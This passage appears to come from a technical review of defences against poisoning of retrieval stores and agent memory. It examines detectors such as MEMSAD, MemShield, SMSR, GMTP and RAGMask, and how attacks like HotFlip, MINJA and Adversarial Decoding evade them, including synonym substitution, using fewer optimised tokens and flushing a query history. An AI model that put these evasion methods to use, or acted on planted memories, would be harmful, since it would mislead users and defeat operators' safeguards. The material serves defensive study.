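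Finally, they trained a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on everything the tests could measure about a batch, including the similarities between documents, the shape of the group and its position relative to the sentinels. The classifier perfectly separated attacks from ordinary uploads, even those on niche topics.

To make the task harder, Pathak and Sharma created legitimate batches in the same region as the attack. The AUROC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. At a false positive rate of 1% on a stream that included such batches, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the legitimate batches in the attack's region.

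The 4.2% therefore depends on how often real users upload documents to such a region. The researchers created the legitimate batches by moving groups of real document vectors into the region. The classifier handled niche topics correctly when their vectors had not been moved. If real uploads rarely land in these regions, an operator could reject nearly everything there and lose few legitimate documents. A growing store that often takes in new subjects might have many such uploads.

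### What Proposition 1 covers

Pathak and Sharma support the experiment with a proof about tests of this kind. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of legitimate batches of the same size. The total variation distance TV(A, B) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Proposition 1 states that every test in the class satisfies

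recall − FPR ≤ TV(A, B)

where recall is the share of attack batches that the test flags. The proof is short. Flagging a batch is an event, so its probabilities under A and B can't differ by more than the total variation distance. If the distance were 0.03, a test with a false positive rate of 0.01 could catch at most 4% of attacks. The attacker can choose the width of the cone that makes the distance smallest.

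This inequality holds for any two distributions, so the strength of the result depends on how small the distance is. The classifier experiment is evidence that the distance is small, but it isn't proof, because a classifier can fail to separate two distributions that a better one would separate.

The class is also narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract claims that no admission-time defence stops the attack. The proposition covers only tests that use the vectors of documents arriving together and a fixed set of sentinels. Other evidence available at admission lies outside it:

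- **Wording.** Pathak and Sharma say explicitly that a perplexity filter is outside the class, because it reads the text.
- **Hidden activations and gradients.** The paper does not discuss them, but they fall outside the definition. Two texts can have nearly the same output vector even though the encoder processed them differently.
- **Sparse features.** A sparse autoencoder that reads only the output vector is inside the class, because its features add no information to that vector. One that reads hidden layers is outside.

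The proof doesn't rule out methods outside the class, but that doesn't show that they work. The encoder computes both its hidden activations and its output vector from the passage's text, so they can't contain evidence that the text lacks. Reading them may still make some of the evidence in the text easier to find.

Pathak and Sharma argue that text filters would not help in practice, but they tested only a perplexity filter. It flagged all the documents they made with HotFlip but none of the fluent documents, whose median perplexity was 33, compared with 41 for clean text.

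The fluent documents produced the 88% result, but the paper reports only that they passed the gate for single documents. Ten texts that repeat the same question and claim might well fail the batch test for similar documents. HotFlip produced the text version that the trained classifier could not detect, but the perplexity filter catches HotFlip text. The experiments therefore don't show any set of real texts passing the gate, the batch tests and the perplexity filter.

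### Signals from outside the encoder

A defender can also wait to see which queries retrieve a new document. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that runs at retrieval and combines how many of a query's top results entered the store recently with how many different queries retrieve the same group of new documents. A legitimate upload on a new topic should match various queries about that topic, whereas the planted cone matches essentially one.

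The paper tested the detector on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate new uploads. The detector caught all the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The paper did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector, but it lists several ways to evade detection, such as targeting a popular question, adding the documents slowly, or sending fake queries to make the documents look useful.

The method suits a search service with many users better than one person's agent. A genuine note about a friend's new address might also be retrieved for only one question, and the agent may have too few other queries to show whether the note is in demand.

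Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, use records of who wrote each memory and when. Their detector examines the k entries retrieved for a query and computes three numbers between 0 and 1:

- The share of pairs of entries written within a set time of each other.
- One minus the number of different writers divided by k.
- The largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session label.

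In one example, the agent retrieves four entries. The same writer added three of them within four seconds in one session, and the fourth comes from Wikipedia. Three of the six pairs are close in time, so the first number is 0.50. There are two writers, so the second is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. Three of the four entries share a session, so the third is 0.75. A logistic model weights and combines these numbers into a score of 0.91. This exceeds the threshold of 0.78, so the detector flags the group without using its text. An LLM then judges the groups that the score does not flag.

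Across 48 combinations of language model, retriever and dataset, MemShield had a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.096. The LLM judge alone had an average recall of 0.38. MemShield's recall fell to 0.87 when the attacker spread the entries over time, 0.73 when they used different writers, and 0.47 when they evaded all three measures. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude attacks in which only one of the retrieved entries is planted, because the detector has nothing to compare. The MemPoison attack by Wang and colleagues, which needs only one entry, would be out of scope.

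A false positive rate of 0.096 is high, since it means flagging almost one clean retrieval in ten. The rate could be even higher for a personal assistant. If a user describes a planned trip in one conversation, the agent may save several entries with the same writer, time and session, which is the pattern MemShield treats as suspicious.

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied a later stage of the attack, when the agent acts on a planted memory. If the agent must call a memory tool to get the attacker's payload, such as the address to send data to, that call has to appear in the log before the agent sends the message. The call appeared first in all 289 successful attacks of this kind.

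Honest agents follow the same pattern when they look up a colleague's address and then send an email. Across 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be real. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper, but has withdrawn that recommendation and now reports that the claim that it works as a standalone detector has been falsified. A check for recipients outside the company didn't solve the problem, since it flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails in one test.

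The pattern is also missing from the log when the agent's framework searches memory by embedding and inserts the results into the prompt automatically. In a MINJA-style attack on GPT-4.1, the pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks that used a memory tool, but in none of the 141 where the framework supplied the memory. An operator can fix this by logging the framework's own lookups, but that would not reduce the false alarms, because legitimate emails often depend on memory too.

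## MEMSAD: flagging memories that sit too close to past queries

A planted memory has to lie close to the question it targets, so Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, compares each new memory with questions the agent has recently received and rejects it if it is unusually close to them. The check takes about a millisecond and runs before the agent saves the memory. MEMSAD checks each memory separately, so it has no defence against coordinated groups of memories like those Pathak and Sharma used to defeat a similar check.

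### Scoring a new memory

The detector keeps a rolling history H of recent queries and a reference set of memories known to be clean. For each new memory c, it does the following:

1. Embed c with the encoder that the agent uses for retrieval.
2. Compute the cosine between c and every query in H, and take the highest value, s_max, and the average, s_mean.
3. Combine them into one score, s(c) = α·s_max + (1 − α)·s_mean, with α = 0.5.
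4. Reject c if s(c) > μ + κσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean reference memories' scores.

The maximum responds to a memory aimed at one question, and the average responds to one aimed at many. Gowda's main experiments use 50 reference memories and κ = 2.

Suppose the clean memories have a mean score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the threshold is 0.40 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.56. An attacker plants a note saying that the user's rent now goes to a different bank account. Its highest cosine with a past query is 0.90 and its average is 0.50, so it scores 0.70 and the detector rejects it. The user then tells the agent which account really pays the rent. The resulting note has a highest cosine of 0.86 and an average of 0.38, so it scores 0.62 and the detector rejects it too.

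Raising κ to 3 would move the threshold to 0.64, which admits the genuine note and still blocks the planted one. It would also admit any planted note that scores up to 0.64. This tradeoff is hard to avoid because useful memories are close to the questions a user asks. False alarms will therefore mostly affect memories that answer recurring questions.

MEMSAD would need to be modified for some agents. The agents in Dong and colleagues' tests look up each record by the query that produced it. If that query is already in the history, the new record matches it perfectly, whether clean or poisoned.

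### What gradient coupling proves

Gowda supports the detector with a theorem about an attacker who tries to lower the detection score. Let e be the planted memory's embedding, q* the question the attacker is targeting, and R(e) = cos(e, E(q*)) the similarity that the retriever uses. If the detection score D is an increasing function g of that similarity, then

D(e) = g(R(e)) and ∇D(e) = g′(R(e)) · ∇R(e)

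The two gradients point in the same direction, and they are equal when D is the similarity. Any small move that lowers the detection score therefore also lowers the similarity to the target question. The theorem assumes that the embeddings have length 1, that the encoder is well behaved, and that the attacker can move the embedding continuously.

This result follows almost directly from the detector's design, which measures the same similarity that the retriever ranks by. An attacker may still succeed, because a memory with lower similarity can still be retrieved. Suppose a detector uses only the maximum similarity, with a threshold of 0.56, and the fifth-closest clean memory has a cosine of 0.45 with the target question. A planted memory at 0.55 passes the check and still reaches the top five. Such a position exists whenever the detector admits a clean memory that the retriever returns.

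The theorem is also weaker for the score MEMSAD uses, which includes the average. Gowda assumes that the gradients of the maximum and the average do not strongly oppose each other, and wrongly concludes that any move that lowers the combined score also lowers the maximum. For example, if the gradient of the maximum is (1, 0) and the gradient of the average is (0, 1), the assumption holds and the combined gradient is (0.5, 0.5). A move of (0.1, −0.3) then raises the maximum by 0.1 but lowers the combined score by 0.1. In practice, the attacker would do this by moving the memory away from the other questions in the history while keeping it close to the target. The strict guarantee holds only for a detector that uses the maximum alone.

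### The certified radius

The theorem leads to a certificate, a condition under which the detector must catch the planted memory whatever else the attacker does. Let s_adv be the planted memory's cosine with the target question, and s̄ the highest cosine that any clean reference memory has with it. MEMSAD guarantees detection if

s_adv − s̄ > κσ + η

The term η allows for error in a threshold estimated from N reference memories. Gowda's bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

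η = σ · ( 1/√N + κ/√(2(N − 1)) ) · √(2 ln(4/δ))

With 50 reference memories, κ = 2 and 95% confidence, η is about equal to σ. In the rent example, η is 0.08, so the guarantee applies only if the planted memory's cosine with the question exceeds that of every clean reference memory by more than 0.24. If the closest reference memory has a cosine of 0.50, the guarantee covers only planted memories above 0.74. A planted memory at 0.60 would outrank every reference memory but fall outside the guarantee.

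The certificate also requires the target question to be in the history. Otherwise the planted memory's highest recorded similarity could be much lower than its similarity to the target question. This requirement fails when a user asks something for the first time, such as a new doctor's address, though it may hold for a question they ask every month, such as one about their rent. An attacker who can chat with the agent might also be able to push the target question out of the history. In Gowda's timing test the history held 20 queries, so sending 20 unrelated ones could be enough.

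A longer history would make that harder, but old queries make the threshold less accurate as the user's interests change. Gowda calculates that the best history length is proportional to (σ/Δ)^(2/3), where Δ is the drift in scores per query. With σ = 0.08 and Δ = 0.001, this gives about 19 queries, multiplied by a constant that the analysis doesn't specify. The certificate holds only if the history covers every question an attacker might target, which could take far more queries.

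### Results on 1,000 memories

Gowda tested MEMSAD against AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM, using the store of 1,000 synthetic entries and the MiniLM encoder. The table gives the share of planted entries that each defence caught. The probe check rejects an entry if its average cosine similarity with 16 fixed questions exceeds 0.19, and the text rules check the wording for suspicious patterns.

| Defence | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM | False positive rate |
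|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Probe check | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Text rules | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Watermark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Composite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

MEMSAD ranks entries better than these detection rates suggest. Its AUROC was 0.914 on MINJA and 0.816 on InjecMEM, but many planted entries scored below the strict threshold. In a smaller store of 200 entries, lowering κ from 2 to 1 raised detection of InjecMEM from 40% to 80%. The false positive rate at the lower setting was 10%, so an agent that saves 50 legitimate memories a day would lose about five of them.

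The detection rates are based on few planted entries. The 0.40 rate for MINJA, for example, is four out of ten. In other tests with five planted entries per attack, MEMSAD caught 80% to 100% of the MINJA entries, depending on the encoder. The share of InjecMEM entries it caught ranged from none with a paraphrase-trained MiniLM to all with E5.

The false positive rate of zero comes from 20 trials with 1,000 clean entries each. The rate rose when Gowda changed the queries used to set the threshold. The detector flagged 9% to 14% of clean entries with queries from the right domain, 37% when half the queries were from the right domain, and 95% with random queries. Clean memories are not very similar to random queries, so the threshold is set too low, and nearly every memory exceeds it when the user asks real questions. A new user has no past queries for setting the threshold properly.

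Gowda also compared MEMSAD with general outlier tests. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.69 on the three attacks, and at its usual threshold it flagged 96% of clean memories, because legitimate memories vary widely in subject. The energy score, which combines a memory's similarities to past queries and gives most weight to the highest, did much better and beat MEMSAD on MINJA (0.969 against 0.914). For agent memory, closeness to past queries seems to be a better signal than distance from other memories.

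But GPT-4o-mini, which read the text of the entries, did better still. It caught all 20 planted entries from each attack and flagged none of the 50 clean ones, though it took 1.2 seconds per entry. The task was easy because the planted entries contained commands such as "override all safety checks". The same model missed nearly all of the fluent MIRAGE documents in Chen, He and colleagues' tests. Gowda did not test MEMSAD on poison like that, so these experiments don't show that MEMSAD can detect what a text classifier misses.

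Gowda simulated 20 agents with a shared memory, planted five MINJA-style entries, and let the agents sometimes save what they retrieved. Without a defence, the poison reached 90% of the agents in 14 steps and eventually all of them. At κ = 2, MEMSAD's partial detection reduced the number of new poisoned entries from 23 to 18 but did not slow the spread. Setting κ to 1 stopped the spread completely.

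### Calibrating with the attacker's trigger

MEMSAD's detection of AgentPoison rises from 0.00 to 1.00, with no false positives, if the defender uses what Gowda calls triggered calibration, which replaces the ordinary queries in the history with queries that contain the attacker's trigger phrase. Clean memories are less similar to these queries, so the threshold falls from about 0.48 to 0.43, while the planted entries are designed to be very similar to them.

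A defender could do this only with examples of triggered queries. An ordinary query history is unlikely to contain any when MEMSAD checks the entry, because the victim's triggered query comes later. A defender who already knew the trigger could search new entries for it directly.

The rate of 0.00 is therefore the better estimate for an attack the defender hasn't seen before. Triggered calibration could be more useful after an incident, when an operator who has found one suspicious query could add it to the history and rescan the whole memory for other entries that match it.

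### The synonym loophole

Gowda then tested an attacker who knows the detector's mean, standard deviation and κ. The attacker replaces words with synonyms, choosing swaps that lower the detection score while keeping the entry in the top five results.

| Attack | Entries that evaded MEMSAD | Words changed per entry | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 4.2 | −0.01 |
| MINJA | 80% | 3.8 | −0.02 |
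| InjecMEM | 100% | 5.1 | −0.01 |

Retrieval success did not fall for any of the attacks. Gowda explains that gradient coupling applies to continuous moves through embedding space, whereas replacing a word is a jump from one text to another. Encoders trained on paraphrases give nearly the same vector to texts that differ by a synonym. If each swap moves the vector by at most ε, r swaps change both the similarity to the target question and the detection score by at most rε. With ε = 0.004 and 5.1 swaps, this bound is about 0.02.

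This bound explains why the retriever still returns the entry, but it doesn't explain why the detector misses it. If the detection score can fall by only 0.02, an entry that scores 0.70 can't drop below a threshold of 0.56. Synonyms can get an entry past the detector only if its score was already close to the threshold.

Other results in the paper also make the evasion rates hard to interpret. With ordinary calibration, MEMSAD missed all the AgentPoison entries and 80% of the InjecMEM ones even before synonym substitution. In a separate comparison, after substitution, it caught 80% of MINJA entries and, with triggered calibration, all of the AgentPoison entries. Gowda reports that MINJA met the certificate's condition after substitution, with a margin of 0.13 where 0.08 was enough. If every entry had met that condition and the other assumptions held, none could have evaded detection.

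The more general weakness is that a plausible false memory, such as the forged email about a colleague's new address, may score no higher than a genuine one, even without synonyms.

Gowda's partial repair, MEMSAD+, adds a test of character n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive letters. Words such as "delete" and "remove" may have similar embeddings, but they share few letters. The test counts the n-grams in a new memory and compares their distribution p with the distribution p₀ in clean memories, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

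JSD(p, p₀) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(p₀ ‖ m), where m = ½ (p + p₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. MEMSAD+ rejects an entry if either this value or the original score is too high. It raised detection of InjecMEM from 20% to 60% for the original entries and from 0% to 40% after synonym substitution. Detection of MINJA after synonym substitution stayed at 80%.

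The improvement comes entirely from the text, since the n-gram test doesn't use the encoder. The test may also add false alarms, because memories that contain code, unusual names or another language would have unusual n-grams too. The comparison doesn't include a count of these false alarms.

### Why the composite result depends on watermarking

The composite defence caught every planted entry without a false alarm. In the latest version of the paper, the defence rejects an entry if MEMSAD, the probe check or a watermark test flags it. Earlier drafts described a weighted sum of several tests instead.

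The watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording of legitimate entries. In the character-based version, a secret key marks a share γ = 0.45 of the printable characters as "green", and the system words each legitimate entry so that it contains more green characters than chance would give. For an entry with n characters, g of them green, the test computes

z = (g − γn) / √( γ(1 − γ)n )

and rejects the entry if z is below 1.5. With 100 characters, chance alone would give about 45 green ones. An entry with 55 has a z of 2.0 and passes, while one with 50 has a z of 1.0 and fails. Short entries have little room for the pattern, so a stricter threshold would reject many legitimate ones.

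Gowda credits MEMSAD with the composite's perfect score on MINJA, because the agent saves MINJA's entries itself and they could bypass the watermark. The detection rates in the main comparison don't support this. MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA's entries and the probe check caught 7%. Together they could catch at most 47% on MINJA and 80% on InjecMEM, so the watermark test must account for the rest.

In the simulation, planted entries had no watermark. But if an attacker persuades a real agent to save a false record, the agent's normal saving process might add the watermark, and the record would then pass the test. Gowda acknowledges that watermarking fails silently when automatic storage bypasses the operator's control over what enters the memory. MINJA and the sleeper attacks work through this kind of storage, so the perfect score is little evidence that watermarking would detect them.

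### Signed memories and SMSR's guarantee

A digital signature can replace the watermark without changing the memory's wording. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a trusted server computes a keyed code (HMAC) for each memory from its content, session and time, and the agent ignores any memory without a valid code. This reduced the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. It doesn't stop poisoned memories written by a legitimate user, or by an agent that an attacker has misled, because those memories receive valid codes.

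SMSR's second part limits the damage from signed poison by voting:

1. Retrieve the m = 20 signed memories closest to the query.
2. Draw k = 5 of them at random and have the LLM answer from those alone.
3. Repeat the draw until there are five answers.
4. Have a judge model label each answer correct, malicious or neither, and return an answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 memories is poisoned, each draw includes it with probability 5/20 = 0.25. The attacker needs a malicious majority, so at least three of the five draws must include it. The chance of that is

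δ = Σ_{i=3}^{5} C(5, i) · 0.25^i · 0.75^(5−i) ≈ 0.104

This is an upper bound because it assumes the LLM repeats the false claim every time it reads the memory. Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0% over 450 trials. In another test, the attacker only sent queries, and the agent wrote and signed the poison itself. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned memories grows. The bound is 40.2% when two of the 20 memories are poisoned and 68.4% when three are. The guarantee also weakens in a small store. With ten clean memories and one poisoned memory, the bound was 41.5% and the measured rate was 37.8%. Each query needs ten model calls instead of one, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 90% to 85%.

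A personal agent could lose more than that, because if only one of the 20 memories contains a colleague's real new address, that memory too has only about a 10% chance of appearing in most of the draws. The method also relies on the judge to recognise malicious answers, which is difficult when the answers involve private facts.

MEMSAD's certificate covers planted memories that are much closer to a known question than clean memories are, while SMSR's covers planted memories at any distance, as long as few of the retrieved candidates are poisoned. Sharma also argues that no deterministic filter can give a worst-case guarantee if it judges memories only by their content and the query, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant text that contains a false claim. The proof implicitly assumes that the filter admits useful memories and can't tell which claims are false. MEMSAD's certificate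 doesn't contradict this result, because such a text doesn't have to be closer to the question than a genuine memory is.

In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested simplified versions of both approaches against a compromised plugin with permission to write to memory. The plugin saves notes falsely claiming that the agent has already completed a safety check, so the agent skips it. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time when signatures were the only defense. It succeeded 85% of the time against an anomaly detector that dropped notes unlike the agent's usual ones, when the attacker reworded the notes. That detector compared words rather than embeddings and ignored past queries, so the result isn't a direct test of MEMSAD. The signature test also didn't include SMSR's voting.

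Their own defence ignores the wording and keeps a separate, tamper-evident log of the safety checks the agent has run. The agent may skip a check only if the log has a record of it, which reduced the attack's success to zero without blocking legitimate skips. This works for claims about the agent's own actions, but the log can't be used to verify a colleague's address or which account pays the rent.

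## GMTP: using the encoder's gradients to find the words that force a match

MEMSAD and the outlier tests use only the finished vector, which doesn't show which words produced it. GMTP (Gradient-based Masked Token Probability), from Kim and colleagues, uses the encoder's gradients to find those words and a language model to check whether they fit the surrounding text. It catches nearly all passages built by swapping tokens, and also a more readable kind of poisoned passage that often gets past a perplexity filter. But GMTP uses the encoder only to choose which words to check. It still removes passages based on odd wording, so a false passage written in natural prose should pass.

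### From gradients to a score

HotFlip uses the gradient to choose which tokens to insert. GMTP uses the same gradient to find tokens that an attacker may have inserted. For a query q and a retrieved passage d, it computes a value for each token t:

g_t = ‖∇_{e_t} sim(q, d)‖

Here e_t is the token's input vector, as in HotFlip, and a large g_t means that the match depends heavily on that token. GMTP then does the following:

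1. Keep the tokens whose g_t is above the passage's average, up to the ten largest.
2. Mask each of these tokens and use BERT, a small language model that fills in missing words, to estimate the probability of the original token.
3. Average the five lowest probabilities. Kim and colleagues call this the P-score.
4. Remove the passage if its P-score is below a threshold, and put the next passage in the ranking in its place.

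The threshold is a tenth of the average P-score of 1,000 passages known to be relevant to a query. On Natural Questions with DPR, the retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues, that average was 0.225, so the threshold was 0.0225.

One of the planted passages in the paper begins "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign" and ends with a claim about school uniforms. Suppose the ten largest gradients fall on those six words and on four words of the claim. BERT might give the four claim words probabilities between 0.1 and 0.6, "approved" 0.002, and the other five words 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0002, 0.0006 and 0.0003. The P-score is then 0.0004, far below the threshold, so GMTP removes the passage.

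A forged note in an agent's memory might read, "The rent now goes to the new account at Northfield Bank." Suppose the gradient picks out "rent" (0.20), "goes" (0.30), "new" (0.15), "account" (0.45), "Northfield" (0.0001) and "Bank" (0.50). The five lowest values average 0.22, so the note passes. A genuine note about a change of account would score about the same.

The second example also shows why GMTP averages five probabilities instead of taking the lowest. Many good passages contain one or two rare words that matter for the match, and Kim and colleagues found that averaging too few tokens removed such passages. A genuine memory with an account number or email address might still fail, because it could have five tokens that BERT can't predict.

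An attacker can get a few strange tokens past a perplexity filter by padding the passage with ordinary prose. Padding helps less against GMTP, because GMTP checks only the words that affect the match. But GMTP needs a query, so it can't score a memory when the agent saves it unless the operator supplies questions that the memory might answer.

### Does the gradient find the right words?

Chang and colleagues doubted that a defender could find the tokens an attacker had added. Masking exactly the tokens their own attack had added made the retriever return the planted text much less often, but masking ten tokens at random made no difference. Many of the added tokens were common words such as "business", which a search for unusual vocabulary would miss.

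The gradient finds the attacker's tokens much better than random selection does. In Kim and colleagues' tests with DPR, between 79% and 95% of the tokens that GMTP singled out were ones the attacker had added. BERT can still give a common word a low probability if it doesn't fit its sentence, but when an added word does fit, its probability gives no sign that the attacker put it there.

The tests don't show how much the gradient contributes to the result. A useful control would mask each token and average the probabilities of the five least likely tokens, without using the encoder. If that worked as well, the encoder would be saving computation but adding little to detection.

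### A more readable attack

The most informative test in the paper uses Adversarial Decoding, an attack designed to avoid the nonsense that HotFlip produces. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning*, have an LLM write the planted text one token at a time. At each step the LLM extends each of up to 50 drafts with its ten likeliest next tokens, and the attack keeps the 50 drafts with the highest score:

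s = average cosine with the target queries + p_no / (p_no + p_yes)

To compute the second term, the attack asks an LLM whether the draft is unintelligible and compares the weight it gives to "No" and "Yes". Without this term, the text had low perplexity but made no sense ("Is Xbox the new Xbox for Xboxes in a lot"). With it, a passage aimed at queries containing the word "olympics" began "Olympic Games are about sports, culture, history". The attack needs the encoder's output vectors but not its gradients. Against Contriever, its passages reached the top ten for 64% of queries containing the chosen word, compared with 69% for HotFlip.

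### The comparison with perplexity

Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on 200 queries from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with DPR and a fine-tuned Contriever as retrievers. The system retrieved ten passages per query, and Llama-2-7B wrote the answers. They ran three attacks:

- PoisonedRAG in its white-box form, with five planted passages per question and 30 optimised tokens in each.
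- Phantom, which uses HotFlip to build passages for any query that contains a trigger word, here "iPhone".
- Adversarial Decoding with the same trigger.

The planted passages in the two trigger attacks told the LLM to refuse to answer.

On PoisonedRAG and Phantom, GMTP had no advantage. It removed at least 98.7% of the planted passages that the retriever had returned, and a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6%. The filters differed on Adversarial Decoding:

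| Retriever | Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Perplexity | 54.8% | 61.7% | 21.0% |
| DPR | GMTP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contriever | Perplexity | 86.7% | 66.5% | 2.1% |
| Contriever | GMTP | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |

GMTP did so well because these passages were less natural than they looked. With DPR, their five least likely tokens had an average probability below 0.1%, compared with at least 14% in clean passages. Kim and colleagues suggest that matching the target queries forces some unlikely words into the text even when the attack also optimises for readability.

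The size of GMTP's lead is less certain because each test of Adversarial Decoding used only five planted documents. With DPR on MS MARCO, for example, the retriever returned them 70 times in total, so the 100% figure comes from detecting the same few texts repeatedly.

GMTP also removed enough good passages to visibly harm normal retrieval, whereas the perplexity filter hardly affected it. The perplexity filter used a fixed threshold of 200, which Kim and colleagues chose because HotFlip passages score above 1,000. A lower threshold would have caught more of the poisoned passages, and the paper doesn't compare the two filters at the same false positive rate.

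### Effect on answers

Removing the planted passages also protected the answers. With DPR, GMTP lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 80.0% to 3.5% and raised the share of correct answers under attack from 18% to 60%. Since GMTP had removed all the planted passages in this test, the remaining 3.5% probably reflects the LLM's own mistakes. TrustRAG, a defence that removes tight clusters of retrieved passages and also consults the LLM's own knowledge, lowered the attack's success rate to 11.5%. But when there was no attack, TrustRAG cut correct answers from 59.5% to 36.0%, while GMTP cut them only to 56.5%.

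GMTP remained effective when Kim and colleagues replaced BERT with a related model, RoBERTa, and when they used ColBERT, a retriever that compares texts token by token. When Yin and colleagues reran GMTP and added two other attacks, between 2% and 9% of attacks still succeeded. GMTP took 14.6 seconds per query, about three times as long as their own method, ProGRank.

### The cost to normal retrieval

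Kim and colleagues report that GMTP removed 3.9% to 5.1% of clean passages when there was no attack. With ten passages per query, it would remove about one clean passage every two queries.

Search quality fell more than one would expect from those rates. The paper measures it with nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results, gives more credit for relevant passages nearer the top, and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. On MS MARCO queries with the trigger word added, nDCG@10 fell from 0.171 to 0.114 with DPR and from 0.468 to 0.332 with Contriever, about 30% in each case. The perplexity filter left the scores at 0.170 and 0.457.

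Removing 5% of passages at random would lower nDCG by only about 5%. If both sets of figures are right, GMTP must have removed relevant passages much more often than irrelevant ones. This is likely because a relevant passage often matches the query through a rare name or technical term, which has a large gradient and is hard for BERT to predict. Answer accuracy fell less than retrieval quality, though with Contriever it still dropped from 71.0% to 59.5% on ordinary MS MARCO questions.

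In one result, GMTP seems to improve normal retrieval, raising DPR's nDCG@10 on ordinary Natural Questions queries from 0.418 to 0.478. But the two scores may not be comparable, because the paper gives the same unfiltered score, 0.418, for queries with "iPhone" added.

### Using fewer strange words

Kim and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about GMTP. The closest experiment is in an appendix, where they reduced the number of optimised tokens in each PoisonedRAG passage. The table gives the results for DPR on Natural Questions, with 1,000 planted passages. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

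| Optimised tokens | Planted passages retrieved | Share removed by GMTP | Passages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 50.4% | about 140 |
| 5 | 571 | 96.3% | about 21 |
| 10 | 678 | 99.9% | about 1 |
| 30 | 773 | 100% | 0 |

Without a filter, an attacker would choose 30 optimised tokens. Against GMTP, a single token works far better, because the retriever returns fewer planted passages but many more of them reach the LLM. One token is enough for PoisonedRAG because its false claims are already on the subject of the question. The retriever never returned the trigger attacks' passages when they had only one optimised token, because their instructions to refuse have nothing to do with the queries.

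An attacker could also run BERT during the search and reject any token with a low probability. Adversarial Decoding instead optimises how readable an LLM rates the whole text, so its failure against GMTP is weak evidence that an attack targeting the P-score directly would also fail.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attack can screen its tokens for fluency. An LLM first writes true and false passages about the target question. The attack replaces tokens in the true text and then appends the false text. For each replacement, it uses gradients to pick 1,000 candidates and keeps the 100 that give the text the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. Across seven defences on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 61.8% of the time on average against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

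GMTP was not among those defences, but it might have particular trouble with this attack. The attack replaces tokens to spread the planted documents apart, so that the documents don't form a suspicious cluster. The replacements don't have to raise the similarity to the question, because the surrounding text is already on topic. GMTP could therefore use the gradient to select ordinary words from that text and miss the strange ones.

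PoisonedRAG's black-box passages should also pass GMTP, since a copied question is normal English. Jung and colleagues used a much simpler check, removing any retrieved passage with a stretch of text nearly identical to the query. This kept the success rate of the question-copying attacks they tested below 12%. Without an attack, the check lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may miss false information or biased news written without optimisation, and they did not test it on such text. They add that an attacker can't be sure the retriever will return text like this. Newer attacks make that less reassuring, since the retriever usually returned MIRAGE's fluent documents.

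### RAGMask: removing a segment and measuring the match again

GMTP could drop its last step and use only the encoder. RAGMask, from *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), does roughly this, with masking instead of gradients. It retrieves more passages than needed and divides each into segments of m tokens. It then masks one segment at a time and recomputes the passage's similarity to the query. If the similarity falls by more than a set amount δ, it leaves that segment out. Finally, it reranks the passages using the remaining text.

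Suppose an irrelevant product page has a similarity of 0.80 with a query because someone has pasted the query into it. Masking most segments individually lowers the similarity to 0.79, but masking the pasted query lowers it to 0.50. With δ = 0.05, RAGMask leaves out the pasted query, and the page falls in the ranking.

This works even when the added text is fluent. On Natural Questions with Contriever, pasting the query into irrelevant documents succeeded 78% of the time without a defence and 4% with RAGMask. The researchers also trained an LLM to paraphrase irrelevant documents, without copying the query, so that the retriever would return them. The LLM's text had a lower perplexity than the clean documents, but RAGMask still cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 8%.

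RAGMask could also penalise a long, legitimate document that answers a question in just one sentence, because masking that sentence would make the similarity fall sharply too. In clean retrieval, the share of Natural Questions queries with at least one relevant result fell from 78% to 69% with Contriever and from 55% to 35% with ANCE. Those figures come from masking one token at a time, whereas the attack results above use segments of ten tokens.

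A separate experiment on financial questions used the same settings for both measures, with ten-token segments and the paraphrasing attack:

| δ | Clean queries with a relevant result | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 57% |

The last row is odd. A similarity score should hardly ever fall by more than 0.5, so RAGMask should have left nearly every passage intact. The attack should then have succeeded about as often as without a defence. Something other than the masking may account for part of the improvement in the other rows too.

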